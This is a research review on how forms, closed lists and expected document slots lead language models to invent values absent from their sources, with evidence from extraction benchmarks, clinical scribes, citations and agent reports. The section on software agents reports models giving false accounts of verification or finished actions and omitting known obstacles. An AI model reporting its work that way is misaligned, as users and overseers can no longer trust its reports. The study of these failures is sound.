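In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested how much the format matters when the source leaves out the answer. The sources were 40 social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting. They answered in a few sentences of prose, in a form where every field permitted an escape value, and in a form with no escape values, which required a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction.

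These are the percentages of answers that invented a reaction, starting with the model that did so least in prose. Each figure comes from 40 trials (53 for Opus's two forms):

| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form without escape values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 (refused 39 of 53) |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 (refused 40 of 40) |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
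| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 changed the most. It invented a reaction in one of 40 prose answers and never when the form had escape values. When the form had no escape values, it invented one every time. For example, it called opinion "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had not been given.

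In a second test, Usman used 20 support tickets that gave details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but included a note that nobody had transcribed the customer's call. GPT-5.5 again invented answers in 0%, 0% and 100% of trials. This time Usman also reported the results by field. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment, which had to come from a closed list, in 20 of 20 trials. It never invented a quote from the customer, because that field accepted any text and the model could write "no quote available".

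The three Claude models invented nothing about the tickets in any format. When the form had no escape values, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose. Opus returned valid JSON in its own layout, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the tickets included the transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly in 20 of 20 trials, so they were not refusing such forms in general.

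### What the 100% measures

When the form has no escape values, a model can only fill in every field or break the required format. Any value in the sentiment field counts as an invention, so the last column mostly measures whether a model follows the format or refuses. GPT-5.5 and the smallest Qwen model both score 100%, although in their prose answers GPT-5.5 nearly always recognised that the information was missing and the Qwen model hardly ever did.

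"Mixed" may also have been the least committal value on the list. A person who had to tick a box might choose it for the same reason. The entry is still misleading, because whoever reads the database later will take "mixed" as a finding about real replies.

The comparison between prose and the form with escape values is more informative, since a model can admit the gap in both. Averaged over the 13 models, the invention rate was 75% in prose and 77% in the form. Eight of the nine open models already invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, so the form could hardly make them worse. Gemma 4 e4B rose from 65% to 92%, but the larger Gemma fell from 88% to 60%. The form itself therefore doesn't seem to cause much invention. Invention increases when the escape value is removed for a model that would have used it, which in this experiment mainly means GPT-5.5. Haiku showed the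 opposite pattern, inventing a reaction in 58% of trials with an escape value and in none without one.

Even this comparison is imperfect, because simple code scored the forms while a language model judged the prose. A second judge agreed with the first on 93% of answers (0.61 after allowing for chance), and the first judge found no inventions in control answers about posts that came with replies. Only a very large scoring error could explain GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100%.

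Usman concludes from the ticket results that models invent most where they can't hedge, and that the dangerous fields are closed lists and lists with a minimum length. The evidence is good for closed lists. But the customer's complaints were a list with a minimum length, and GPT-5.5 invented them in only 3 of 20 trials, so it could apparently write a disclaimer there too. The invented sentiment also had some basis. GPT-5.5 called the customer "frustrated" after reading that the ticket had high priority and followed three earlier contacts, which makes frustration a reasonable guess but doesn't establish it.

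Instructing models not to guess had little effect when the form had no escape values. Usman told six models not to infer sentiment and to say so when there was no data on the reaction. This instruction had cut inventions from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the task that asked for prose. With the form, GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models invented reactions as often as before. Phi-4 went from 100% to 0% by writing null in every field, and Opus kept its low rate. Usman says that the schema outranks the instruction, but the two conflicted, so every model had to disobey one of them. Each model also had only ten trials, so one that invented a reaction every time could have a true rate as low as 72%. Developers would learn more from a test that combined the instruction with escape values.

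When a model refuses by writing a paragraph of prose, software that expects a completed form will treat the reply as an error. Only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both invented facts and broken forms.

These results come from one researcher working alone with synthetic English examples. Usman reached GPT-5.5 and the Claude models through coding tools that may add hidden instructions, and argues that these could only have made the effect look smaller. That isn't obvious, because instructions for a coding tool might stress exact formatting. The only Google models tested were the open Gemma ones, and newer versions of the other models may behave differently. Results varied so much among the three Claude models, and between posts and tickets for Sonnet, that it would be unwise to predict the result for an untested model.

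### Do models use an escape value when they have one?

In the tests so far, the models saw the schema in the prompt and could ignore it. Usman therefore repeated the social media test with constrained decoding on five open models. Without an escape value they invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials. With one, they invented a reaction every time. None of them ever used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. They used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy, usually after describing the reaction in detail. (Usman gives the total as 203 trials, but the table lists five models with 40 each.)

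Usman suggests that the models don't use the escape value when it would mean giving no answer. However, nine of the 12 uses came from Qwen 2.5 7B and the other three from Llama 3.1 8B, so the pattern rests on two models. A simpler explanation is that the models mostly hadn't treated the replies as missing in the first place, since the same five had invented a reaction in 82% to 100% of their prose answers. The test also didn't include the larger Gemma, which used the escape value most among the open models.

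In the closest independent test, small models used an escape value under constrained decoding, though less often than they should have. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters a user's request and a list of ten tools, which are programs a model can call, such as a weather service. In 200 cases Lee had removed the right tool from the list, so the correct answer was the escape value, "None".

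Lee compared three conditions with the same prompt. In the first, the models could write up to 256 tokens. In the second, they had to stop after one line. In the third, they also had to choose one of the ten names or "None". A form both shortens the answer and limits its wording, and either change could have an effect, so the second condition tests the shorter length alone.

With English requests, the smallest model's rate of correct "None" answers was 59% when it wrote a free single line and 35.5% when it chose from a closed list. The largest model's rate fell from 57% to 48%. With Korean requests, the smallest model's rate rose from 44% to 63.5%, but its free single lines had often been unreadable, and its longer free answers had been about as good as the closed list. Compared with those longer answers, the closed list clearly reduced correct abstentions in four of the six combinations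 of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and clearly increased them in none. With the closed list, the models also picked the right tool more often when there was one. Lee concludes that the restriction fixes unreadable answers without improving the model's judgment, and that it makes the models more likely to name a tool.

Still, Lee's models gave the escape value in roughly 35% to 64% of the cases that called for it, whereas Usman's never gave it for the fields that mattered. Lee's prompt told the models to return "None" when no tool applied, and included worked examples. The task was also different, because Lee's models could compare a request with ten tool names, while Usman's had nothing to compare when the replies were missing.

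A model may invent fewer facts if it first has to state whether it found the information. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up facts such as a bank balance with a tool that always failed, then answer in prose. In 14.1% of 688 trials, the model either stated a value that the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for having none. The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer. The rate fell to 0.87%, with 92 answers improving and one getting worse.

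The added line is also a required field with a closed list, but whatever the tool returns, one of its two values will be true. It comes before the answer, so the model has to classify the result before it starts writing a balance. Usman's escape values, by contrast, were alternatives to "positive" and "mixed" in the same field. No study has compared the two arrangements on the same form.

### Valid forms with wrong values

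Tests of whether models can extract data from documents mostly use sources that contain the answer. They can't measure how often models invent facts that the source leaves out, but they show that a form can be valid even when its contents are wrong.

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. When the text came from Wikipedia, most models followed the schema almost every time, but even the best one got only 83.0% of the values right. The best result was 67.2% for text that software had read from images of documents, and 23.7% for transcripts of meetings. In one meeting, the product was for people aged 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35". Another source called someone a "country music artist", and a model entered "American country music artist". The model made an existing value more specific, as earlier networks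 did when they assigned instruments to the jazz musician Joseph "Flip" Nuñez.

The scores somewhat overstate the errors because values had to match exactly. "United States" received no credit where the reference had "American", and correct items in a different order were also counted as wrong.

Singh and colleagues also enforced the schema for three models on the meeting transcripts. The share of correct values rose by 3.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 3 Flash, and fell by 0.7 for GPT-5.4. Invalid forms scored zero, and enforcement raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's share of valid forms from 86% to 96%. That accounts for most of its improvement, so even the largest gain probably doesn't mean the model read the transcripts better.

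Tenckhoff and colleagues found signs that enforcement replaces blanks with wrong values. They had models extract data from 995 emails, first with the schema only in the prompt and then with software enforcing it as well. These are the results for the 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1:

| Number of emails | Schema in the prompt | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Everything correct | 433 | 364 |
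| At least one value missing | about 43 | about 3 |
| At least one value wrong | about 541 | 631 |

Missing values almost disappeared, but wrong values increased by more than missing ones fell. GPT-4o showed a similar change, with imperfect results rising from 473 to 555 while missing values became rarer. The totals for all the models are harder to interpret, because enforcement also made many previously unreadable outputs readable, and those outputs can contain new mistakes.

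The researchers designed the emails to contain every fact the schema asked for, so a blank was always an error. They may have missed at least one gap, since the printed example of an equipment loan is a reminder that gives no borrower ID, although the schema has a field for one. A model that fills in a field it has misread, instead of leaving it blank, may well do the same when the fact is missing, but this benchmark doesn't test that.

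Other work suggests that enforcement itself isn't the problem. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues mathematically that enforcing a format can't reduce performance if the prompt and the expected format stay the same, and reports experiments in which enforcement matched free decoding or beat it by up to 17.4%. This is compatible with GPT-5.5's results on the missing replies. If the expected format has no escape value, a correct refusal doesn't fit the format and gets no credit in the comparison.

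Models also get values wrong without a schema. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, Hoang gave a travel assistant lists of real flights to present to the user. It changed or dropped 11% to 13% of the values, such as departure times, and the rate was about the same for formatted text, JSON and an enforced schema.

A few extraction benchmarks include fields that should be left blank. Two different benchmarks are called *ExtractBench* (2026). The one from February counts a value as a hallucination if the correct entry is null, and the one from July gives credit for a correct null. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026) includes nulls among its 144,141 expected values. If blanks are rare in such a benchmark, a model could wrongly fill many of them and still get a high overall score.

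### Placeholders that look like data

Some developers tell the model what to write when a required field has no answer. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, a test from Apple of extracting data from images, give these rules for a required field that the model can't fill:

| Type of field | What the model should write |
|---|---|
| Text | "#" |
| Number | 0, or the nearest number that the schema permits |
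| True or false | false |
| Date | 1970-01-01 |
| Closed list | The first value on the list |
| List with a minimum length | That many placeholders |

When the source leaves out a value, the model should use the schema's default if there is one. It may write null only where the schema allows it. The benchmark's reference answers follow the same rules, so a model that follows them scores well.

The instructions also tell the model never to hallucinate values, and a consistent placeholder is easier to detect than a guess that changes each time. But only "#" is obviously a placeholder. A reader can't tell whether 0 means that a restaurant has no parking spaces or that the menu didn't mention parking. "False" turns missing information into a denial, as some models did with the "null" entries in Niu and colleagues' restaurant records. If a closed list of sentiments starts with "positive", every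 post without replies is recorded as getting a positive reaction. By the strict definition, these are invented values, even though the model is following instructions. *VAREX* (2026), another extraction benchmark, avoids the problem by telling models to return null for missing fields.

Another program may later treat the placeholder as a source. In Sethi and colleagues' experiment, the model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45% of the answers were dishonest, compared with 8% when the tool returned no data. Some of the 45% may simply have passed on the word "redacted" as if it were the value, which the researchers also counted as dishonest.

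Default values don't always work as intended either. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a developer had told GPT-5.2 to leave every field of an invoice form at its default if the input contained nothing useful. When the developer gave it empty input in OpenAI's test interface, the model still filled in the form, partly with made-up values. The developer could not reproduce this through the programming interface, so it is only an anecdote. Someone in the thread suggested a schema in which the model first chooses between the invoice form and a short "insufficient_info" form. Like the status line that Sethi and colleagues added, this makes the model classify the information as sufficient or insufficient before it fills in the first field.

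### Invented arguments in tool calls

A tool call also works like a form. The model names the tool and fills in its arguments, which are the values the tool needs, such as a customer number or a date. An invented argument can be harder to notice than an invented fact, because the user usually sees only the answer the model writes afterwards.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a case from a simulated aircraft factory. A user asked about quality problems at the bonding station. The station was listed in the database as S4, but the model searched for "BOND-1", which didn't exist. The search found no records, and the model reported that the station had no problems, although it had more than any other station on the production line that week.

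Chethan, who works at Siemens, then tested the model Qwen3-32B on 72 questions about six simulated businesses. When the arguments accepted any text, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%). When each argument had a closed list of the identifiers in the database, it invented none and answered all 72 questions correctly. (The paper is inconsistent about the other questions. In its text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers returned empty results, but its table lists 27 empty results as a separate group.) The closed lists also came with background information about each station, though Chethan thinks the lists alone would have prevented most of the inventions.

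Chethan's list supplied a fact that the model had lacked, because the right answer, S4, was on it. In PhantomFill, a closed list made GPT-5.5 invent a sentiment every time, because the replies were missing and no list of sentiments could supply them. If a user asked about a station that the factory didn't have, Chethan's list would presumably push the model towards one of the six real stations, and the search would return genuine data about the wrong station. The experiment included no such questions.

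In a conversation, a model has another option, which is to ask the user for the missing value. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used test of tool calls, includes tasks in which the user leaves out something the tool needs. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments*, list scores for several models from 2024 and 2025:

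| Model | Ordinary tasks | Tasks with a missing value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.5% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.5% | 31.5% |

All four did worse when a value was missing. The scores don't show how many of the extra failures involved an invented argument, because a model can also fail by calling the wrong tool or mishandling the user's reply.

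Models seem better at asking for a missing value than at reporting a missing tool. In an example from *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a user said "fill up my car" and Qwen3-8B correctly asked how many litres. When the researchers removed the refuelling tool, the model skipped the refuelling without comment and started the engine. Another model, xLAM-2-8b, tried to buy shares with an ordering tool that was no longer on its list, and filled in all the arguments correctly. When the tool became available again at the next turn, the model placed the order a second time. In 92% of the 78 cases where xLAM-2-8b failed to report a missing tool, it called the tool anyway.

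## Do documents with fixed parts show the same effect?

Readers expect some documents to have certain parts, even when no software requires them. A doctor's note has a heading for the examination, an academic reference has a place for page numbers, and a report on a piece of work normally states a result. If genre pressure exists outside biographies, models should sometimes invent examination findings, page numbers and results when they have none to report.

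To show that the format causes these inventions, an experiment has to change the format while keeping the information the same, as PhantomFill did with its missing replies. Otherwise, a wrong value in an expected slot could be an ordinary mistake, such as a misheard date.

### Clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. Many notes follow the SOAP layout, with sections for what the patient reports (subjective), what the doctor finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. *Beyond human ears*, a commentary on these programs, points out that scribes that only receive sound miss anything nobody says aloud. Suppose a doctor listens to a patient's heart without commenting on it. The recording contains no finding, but the note has a place for one. If the scribe writes "Heart sounds normal", it has invented the finding, even if the finding is true.

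The commentary also mentions scribes that documented examinations that never happened and diagnoses that did not exist. The invented examinations are the most obvious candidates for genre pressure, but these are only examples, with no figure for how often such errors occur.

The largest count comes from a 2025 study by Asgari and colleagues, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups and found that 1.47%, or about 190 sentences, contained something with no basis in the original data. They judged 44% of these errors serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. If a note has 20 sentences and errors occur independently, about 26% of notes would contain at least one. Differences in what researchers count, such as whole notes rather than sentences, may partly explain why the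 rates listed in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

Scribes seem to omit facts more often than they invent them. Asgari and colleagues found an omission rate of 3.45%, and *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* found omissions with all six products it compared. These omissions aren't evidence against genre pressure, because they concern facts the consultation did contain. A note that omits a symptom under one heading can still include an invented finding under another.

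*Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* breaks errors down by slot, which is more informative than an overall rate. The models summarized thrombectomy reports, which describe the removal of a clot from a stroke patient's artery. Four models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. The side of the affected vessel accounted for 45% of the hallucinations and the name of the reopened vessel for another 31%. One model named the pericallosal artery and a segment called A1, although the report's findings mentioned neither. The researchers suggest that the models mixed up terms because radiology reports often repeat sides and vessel names, and because there are many vessel segments.

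These results are consistent with genre pressure, since we would expect such a summary to name a vessel and a side. But a model also has more chances to get a detail wrong when that detail appears in every summary. Reports on reopening an artery normally name the artery, so in many of these errors the model probably replaced a detail the source gave rather than supplying one it left out.

Birth dates illustrate the same problem. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that used video as well as sound recorded simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, recording 36 incorrectly and omitting 10. Nine of the 36 were birth dates. The correct dates were probably available, because the researchers found the errors by comparing the scribe's output with a human's record of the same histories. These errors may therefore not be inventions,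 although generators typically invent details like birth dates. Most of the other errors also look like confusion between similar items, such as 145 mg recorded as 160 mg.

One error is harder to classify. The scribe recorded a patient's prawn allergy as "nil known", the conventional entry for patients without allergies. Convention may have made that entry more likely, but it contradicted the source.

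The choice of model matters too. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* reports that Zhang and colleagues found LLaMA-2 invented 27 scores on a standard test of memory and thinking, while GPT-4 invented 3. If both models read the same records, an expected slot for the score can't explain the difference.

A direct test would use pairs of recordings that differ only in whether the doctor states an examination finding. The same model would write up each recording twice, once under the usual headings and once as a plain letter. If headings cause invention, the versions with headings should contain more made-up findings than the letters when the doctor has stated none. Asgari and colleagues' overall rate pools 18 set-ups, and the other studies compare slots or models. These results are consistent with genre pressure, but ordinary errors could also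 produce them.

### Reference lists

A reference to a journal article usually gives the authors, year, title, journal, volume, issue, pages and DOI (a permanent code that identifies the publication). A model writing from memory may have learned that an article exists without learning its page numbers or DOI. It could leave those parts blank, and the reader could still find the article.

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. They then searched databases, journal issues and publishers' websites for all 176 references. They could not trace 35 (20%) to any real work, and another 64 were real but contained at least one error. The other 77 (44%) were completely correct.

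The real references had these errors:

| Slot | Wrong, out of the real references that filled it |
|---|---|
| DOI | 51 of 135 (38%) |
| Volume | 39 of 130 (30%) |
| Pages | 39 of 131 (30%) |
| Issue | 36 of 129 (28%) |
| Year | 33 of 141 (23%) |
| Title | 22 of 141 (16%) |
| Journal | 20 of 132 (15%) |
| Authors | 21 of 141 (15%) |

Titles and authors have low error rates partly because of how the study classified references. Linardon and colleagues counted a reference as real only if its title and authors closely matched an actual publication, so they counted references with badly wrong titles among the 35 inventions. They did not filter the other parts of a reference this way.

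GPT-4o rarely left a slot empty. It omitted the DOI from six of the 141 real references and gave a wrong one in 51. It also supplied DOIs for 33 of the 35 invented works, for which no correct DOI could exist. Of those 33 DOIs, 21 belonged to unrelated articles and 12 did not work.

This is close to what we would expect from genre pressure. Like a birthday, a DOI can't be worked out from the other facts, and a complete reference often includes one. But a model that has learned a DOI imperfectly will also get some of it wrong, so the 51 errors could include failed attempts at recall as well as guesses. The DOIs of invented works are better evidence because there was nothing to recall, though the model had already made up the rest of the reference by then.

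In an earlier study by Mugaanyi and colleagues, which Linardon and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 invented references at similar rates in the natural sciences (27%) and the humanities (23%), but its DOIs were wrong much more often in the humanities (89% against 62%). One possible reason is that many humanities works have no DOI, so that part of the reference has no correct entry.

Linardon and colleagues chose three disorders that differ in how much researchers have written about them. Depression has the largest literature, followed by binge eating disorder and then body dysmorphic disorder, in which people become preoccupied with perceived flaws in their appearance. For each disorder, they requested a general review and a specialised one on digital treatments:

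| Disorder | Review | References | Invented | Real references with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | General | 35 | 3% | 76% |
| | Digital treatments | 33 | 9% | 50% |
| Binge eating | General | 36 | 17% | 60% |
| | Digital treatments | 24 | 46% | 62% |
| Body dysmorphic | General | 31 | 32% | 14% |
| | Digital treatments | 17 | 24% | 54% |

GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on depression, compared with 28% and 29% for the other two disorders. Linardon and colleagues gave the same format instructions each time, so the difference probably comes from how much the model knew. An experiment to isolate genre pressure would instead have to vary the format and keep the information the same.

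More specialised topics did not always lead to more invented references. For body dysmorphic disorder, the specialised review had fewer than the general one, and its real references were much more accurate. But each row of the table comes from a single review, so one unusual output could account for a large difference. The researchers also treated every reference as independent in their significance tests, which probably makes the differences look more certain than they are.

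The prompt also required at least 20 references, an explicit demand that is more like a form's minimum list length than a convention of the genre. About a dozen trials had tested digital treatments for binge eating, and GPT-4o's review of them contained 13 real references and 11 invented ones. This doesn't establish that the model ran out of real works and invented the rest to reach 20, because a review can cite works other than trials. In the specialised review of body dysmorphic disorder, where there were even fewer trials, GPT-4o stopped at 17 references.

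Still, the quota seems to have had more influence than the requested length. GPT-4o met the quota in five of the six reviews, but none of them had more than 1,326 words when the prompt asked for about 2,000. Repeating the requests without the quota would show how much it contributed. Asking only for authors and titles would test whether the model invents fewer facts when the format has fewer slots.

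GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Walters and Wilder found that the share of invented references had already fallen from 55% with GPT-3.5 to 18% with GPT-4.

### Reports by software agents

A software agent carries out a task with tools, such as a file reader or a web search, and then tells the user what it did. Its source is the record of its actions and of what the tools returned. Suppose a user asks for the total sales in a file that turns out to be missing. The agent's final report could go wrong in several ways:

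| Final report | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Total sales were $48,200." | Invented result |
| "I checked the total against the file." | False claim about an action |
| "I have set up the sales page." | True, but leaves out the missing file |
| "The file is missing, so I have no total." | None |

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, these models more often failed in two tests to mention obstacles such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) uses the heading "Blocker Deception" for this kind of test. The card's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), describes the models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra.

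If the agent knew about the obstacle, the information was in its source. Leaving it out is a failure of coverage, like a scribe leaving out a symptom, and every statement in the report may still be true. The omission can mislead a user into thinking the work is complete, but it doesn't show that the agent invented a value to fill a gap.

Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra come closer to measuring invention. In the model's system card, OpenAI (2026) describes coding tasks chosen because they tend to elicit dishonest reports. The test counts false statements about completed actions, access to tools, verification and work still running in the background. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made such statements about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra when both used their maximum reasoning effort.

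False claims of verification fit genre pressure best, because users expect a report on a program to cover whether it works, but the count combines these claims with the other kinds. Some of these claims also contradict the source. An agent's record should list every action it took, so if it contains no test run, the agent did not test the program. By contrast, an infobox that leaves out a person's occupation doesn't imply that the person had none.

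In another test, OpenAI gave the models tasks that would normally need a web search but made the search tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers left out that the tool was unavailable about ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra's. This failure is again an omission. The answers may also contain invented facts in place of the search results, or correct facts from the model's memory, but the test doesn't distinguish between the two.

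OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives rates of 4.2% for that model and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal hallucination benchmark. This appears to be the test in which GPT-6 Astra was three times less likely to misstate what it could do or which tools it had. Such a misstatement is a different error from inventing a sales total.

Sethi and colleagues' experiment with a lookup tool that always failed still provides the clearest count of invented results. The status line nearly eliminated dishonest answers by changing the format without changing the information, so the format of a report can affect how often a model invents a result. But the line also made the model check what the tool had returned, which could explain the improvement without any change in the pressure to state a result. A closer test of genre pressure would use the same failed lookup to compare a request for the bank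 balance with a request for a log of what happened.

Training may also reward agents for appearing to finish a task. OpenAI treats deceptive reports as a possible sign that a model prioritizes completing the task over other considerations. That tendency would produce false claims of success in any format, whereas the effect of genre pressure should depend on whether the report normally has a place for the result. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra differed widely on the same tests, so changes to the model can have a large effect even when the expected report stays the same.

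## How can a model be brought to leave a gap?

If training rewards a model for appearing to finish a task, a different reward should make it more willing to report that something is missing. Kalai and colleagues apply this reasoning to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

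"Why Language Models Hallucinate" looked at ten popular tests and found that nine of them grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model mark each response from 1 to 10. Its marking scale suggests that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains an invented fact.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average score for answering is then

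p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, "footballer" was right about a quarter of the time. Here is what such a guess would earn, next to one that is right 80% of the time:

| Threshold t | Points lost for an error | Average score of a 25% guess | Average score of an 80% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
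| 0.5 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.50 | −1.00 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Some exams for people subtract marks for errors, as India's engineering entrance exam does and older versions of the American SAT did. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the confidence threshold. A model given the threshold can answer more questions at 0.5 than at 0.9, so a single model could do best at both. If the penalty is hidden, the developer has to choose one level of caution, which will suit only some tests.

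The SimpleQA results mentioned earlier, which Kalai and colleagues published with the paper, show how much the scoring matters. Ordinary grading puts o4-mini two points ahead of GPT-5's small reasoning model, although o4-mini made nearly three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would reverse the order. With a penalty of one point, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and the GPT-5 model −4, both lower than the zero a program would score by declining every question. But neither model was told about a penalty, so these totals don't show how either would behave under the proposed rule.

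### Objections to the scoring rule

In some kinds of work, a failed attempt does little harm. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) agrees that leaving wrong guesses unpenalized encourages models to attempt every question, but it argues that in programming, attempts that might fail can still be useful. Kalai and colleagues want to add thresholds to SWE-bench, which runs a model's software fixes against a set of tests. If the tests catch a bad fix, the developer has lost some time, whereas an invented birth date in a biography may go unnoticed. It would make more sense to penalize a model for falsely claiming that its fix works.

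The three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" are also crude. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some errors are more serious than others, and that a model can hedge, leave out a detail or ask a question instead of declining to answer. Their framework counts a biography as an error whether it contains one false statement or ten. They also concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, which depends on the user and the task, so the thresholds in a general test will be somewhat arbitrary.

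The rule also rewards true guesses, which is a more basic problem for reports from a source. Suppose a table omits someone's occupation and the model is 95% sure of it from memory. Even with a threshold of 0.9, writing the occupation is the better choice, although the table doesn't support it. To discourage this, a test has to compare the answer with the source. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test listed on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, now does this. Judges check each piece of work against the source documents, and work with a material hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement.

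The argument also shows only that guessing raises test scores, not that tests made models guess, since developers don't necessarily train models on the same scores. Experiments that change the reward during training provide better evidence.

### Training with credit for declining

SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2018, introduced questions that the accompanying passage can't answer. A later method, R-Tuning, trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with their own version of R-Tuning, in which they sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong.

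Their reinforcement learning method gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. For comparison, they also trained a model with a two-way reward, which gave −1 for declining as well. In both cases the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average. Suppose a group of four contains one right answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers:

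| Answer | Distance from the average, two-way reward | Distance from the average, three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.50 | +1.25 |
| "I don't know" | −0.50 | +0.25 |
| Each wrong answer | −0.50 | −0.75 |

Training with the two-way reward discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer, while training with the three-way reward encourages it in this group. If the other three answers had all been right, "I don't know" would have scored below average under either reward. The model should therefore learn to decline mainly when its answers are usually wrong.

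These are the results for the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, averaged over four sets of factual questions. The model received documents from a search, which did not always contain the answer:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Imitating correct answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| Two-way reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
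| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The two reinforcement learning runs differed only in the reward for declining, yet one model almost never declined and the other declined more than a third of the questions. This is strong evidence that rewards can cause guessing, consistent with Kang and colleagues' earlier results. Per 100 questions, the model trained with the three-way reward gave about 29 fewer wrong answers and about 8 fewer right ones than the model from the other run. It still gave more right answers than the untrained model. Without the documents, it gave 43 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer right ones than the other model.

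Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining. On CRAG, the question set they had trained on, the results were:

| Reward for declining | Confidence at which answering pays | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 mostly replaced wrong answers with abstentions, reducing errors by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1 points. The next increase replaced more right answers than wrong ones, reducing errors by 3.6 points and right answers by 6.1 points.

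This training discourages wrong answers, but it doesn't always discourage invented values. A judge compared each answer with the known correct one, so the model got full credit for a true answer from memory even if the documents didn't support it. The method also increased abstention less when a question named the possible answers, as in "Which is larger, A or B?" On these questions, errors fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, mainly because the model was right more often. It declined 14.6% of them, up from 10.7%. We can't assume that the model would leave a field blank when a form offers a fixed list of values and the source supports none of them.

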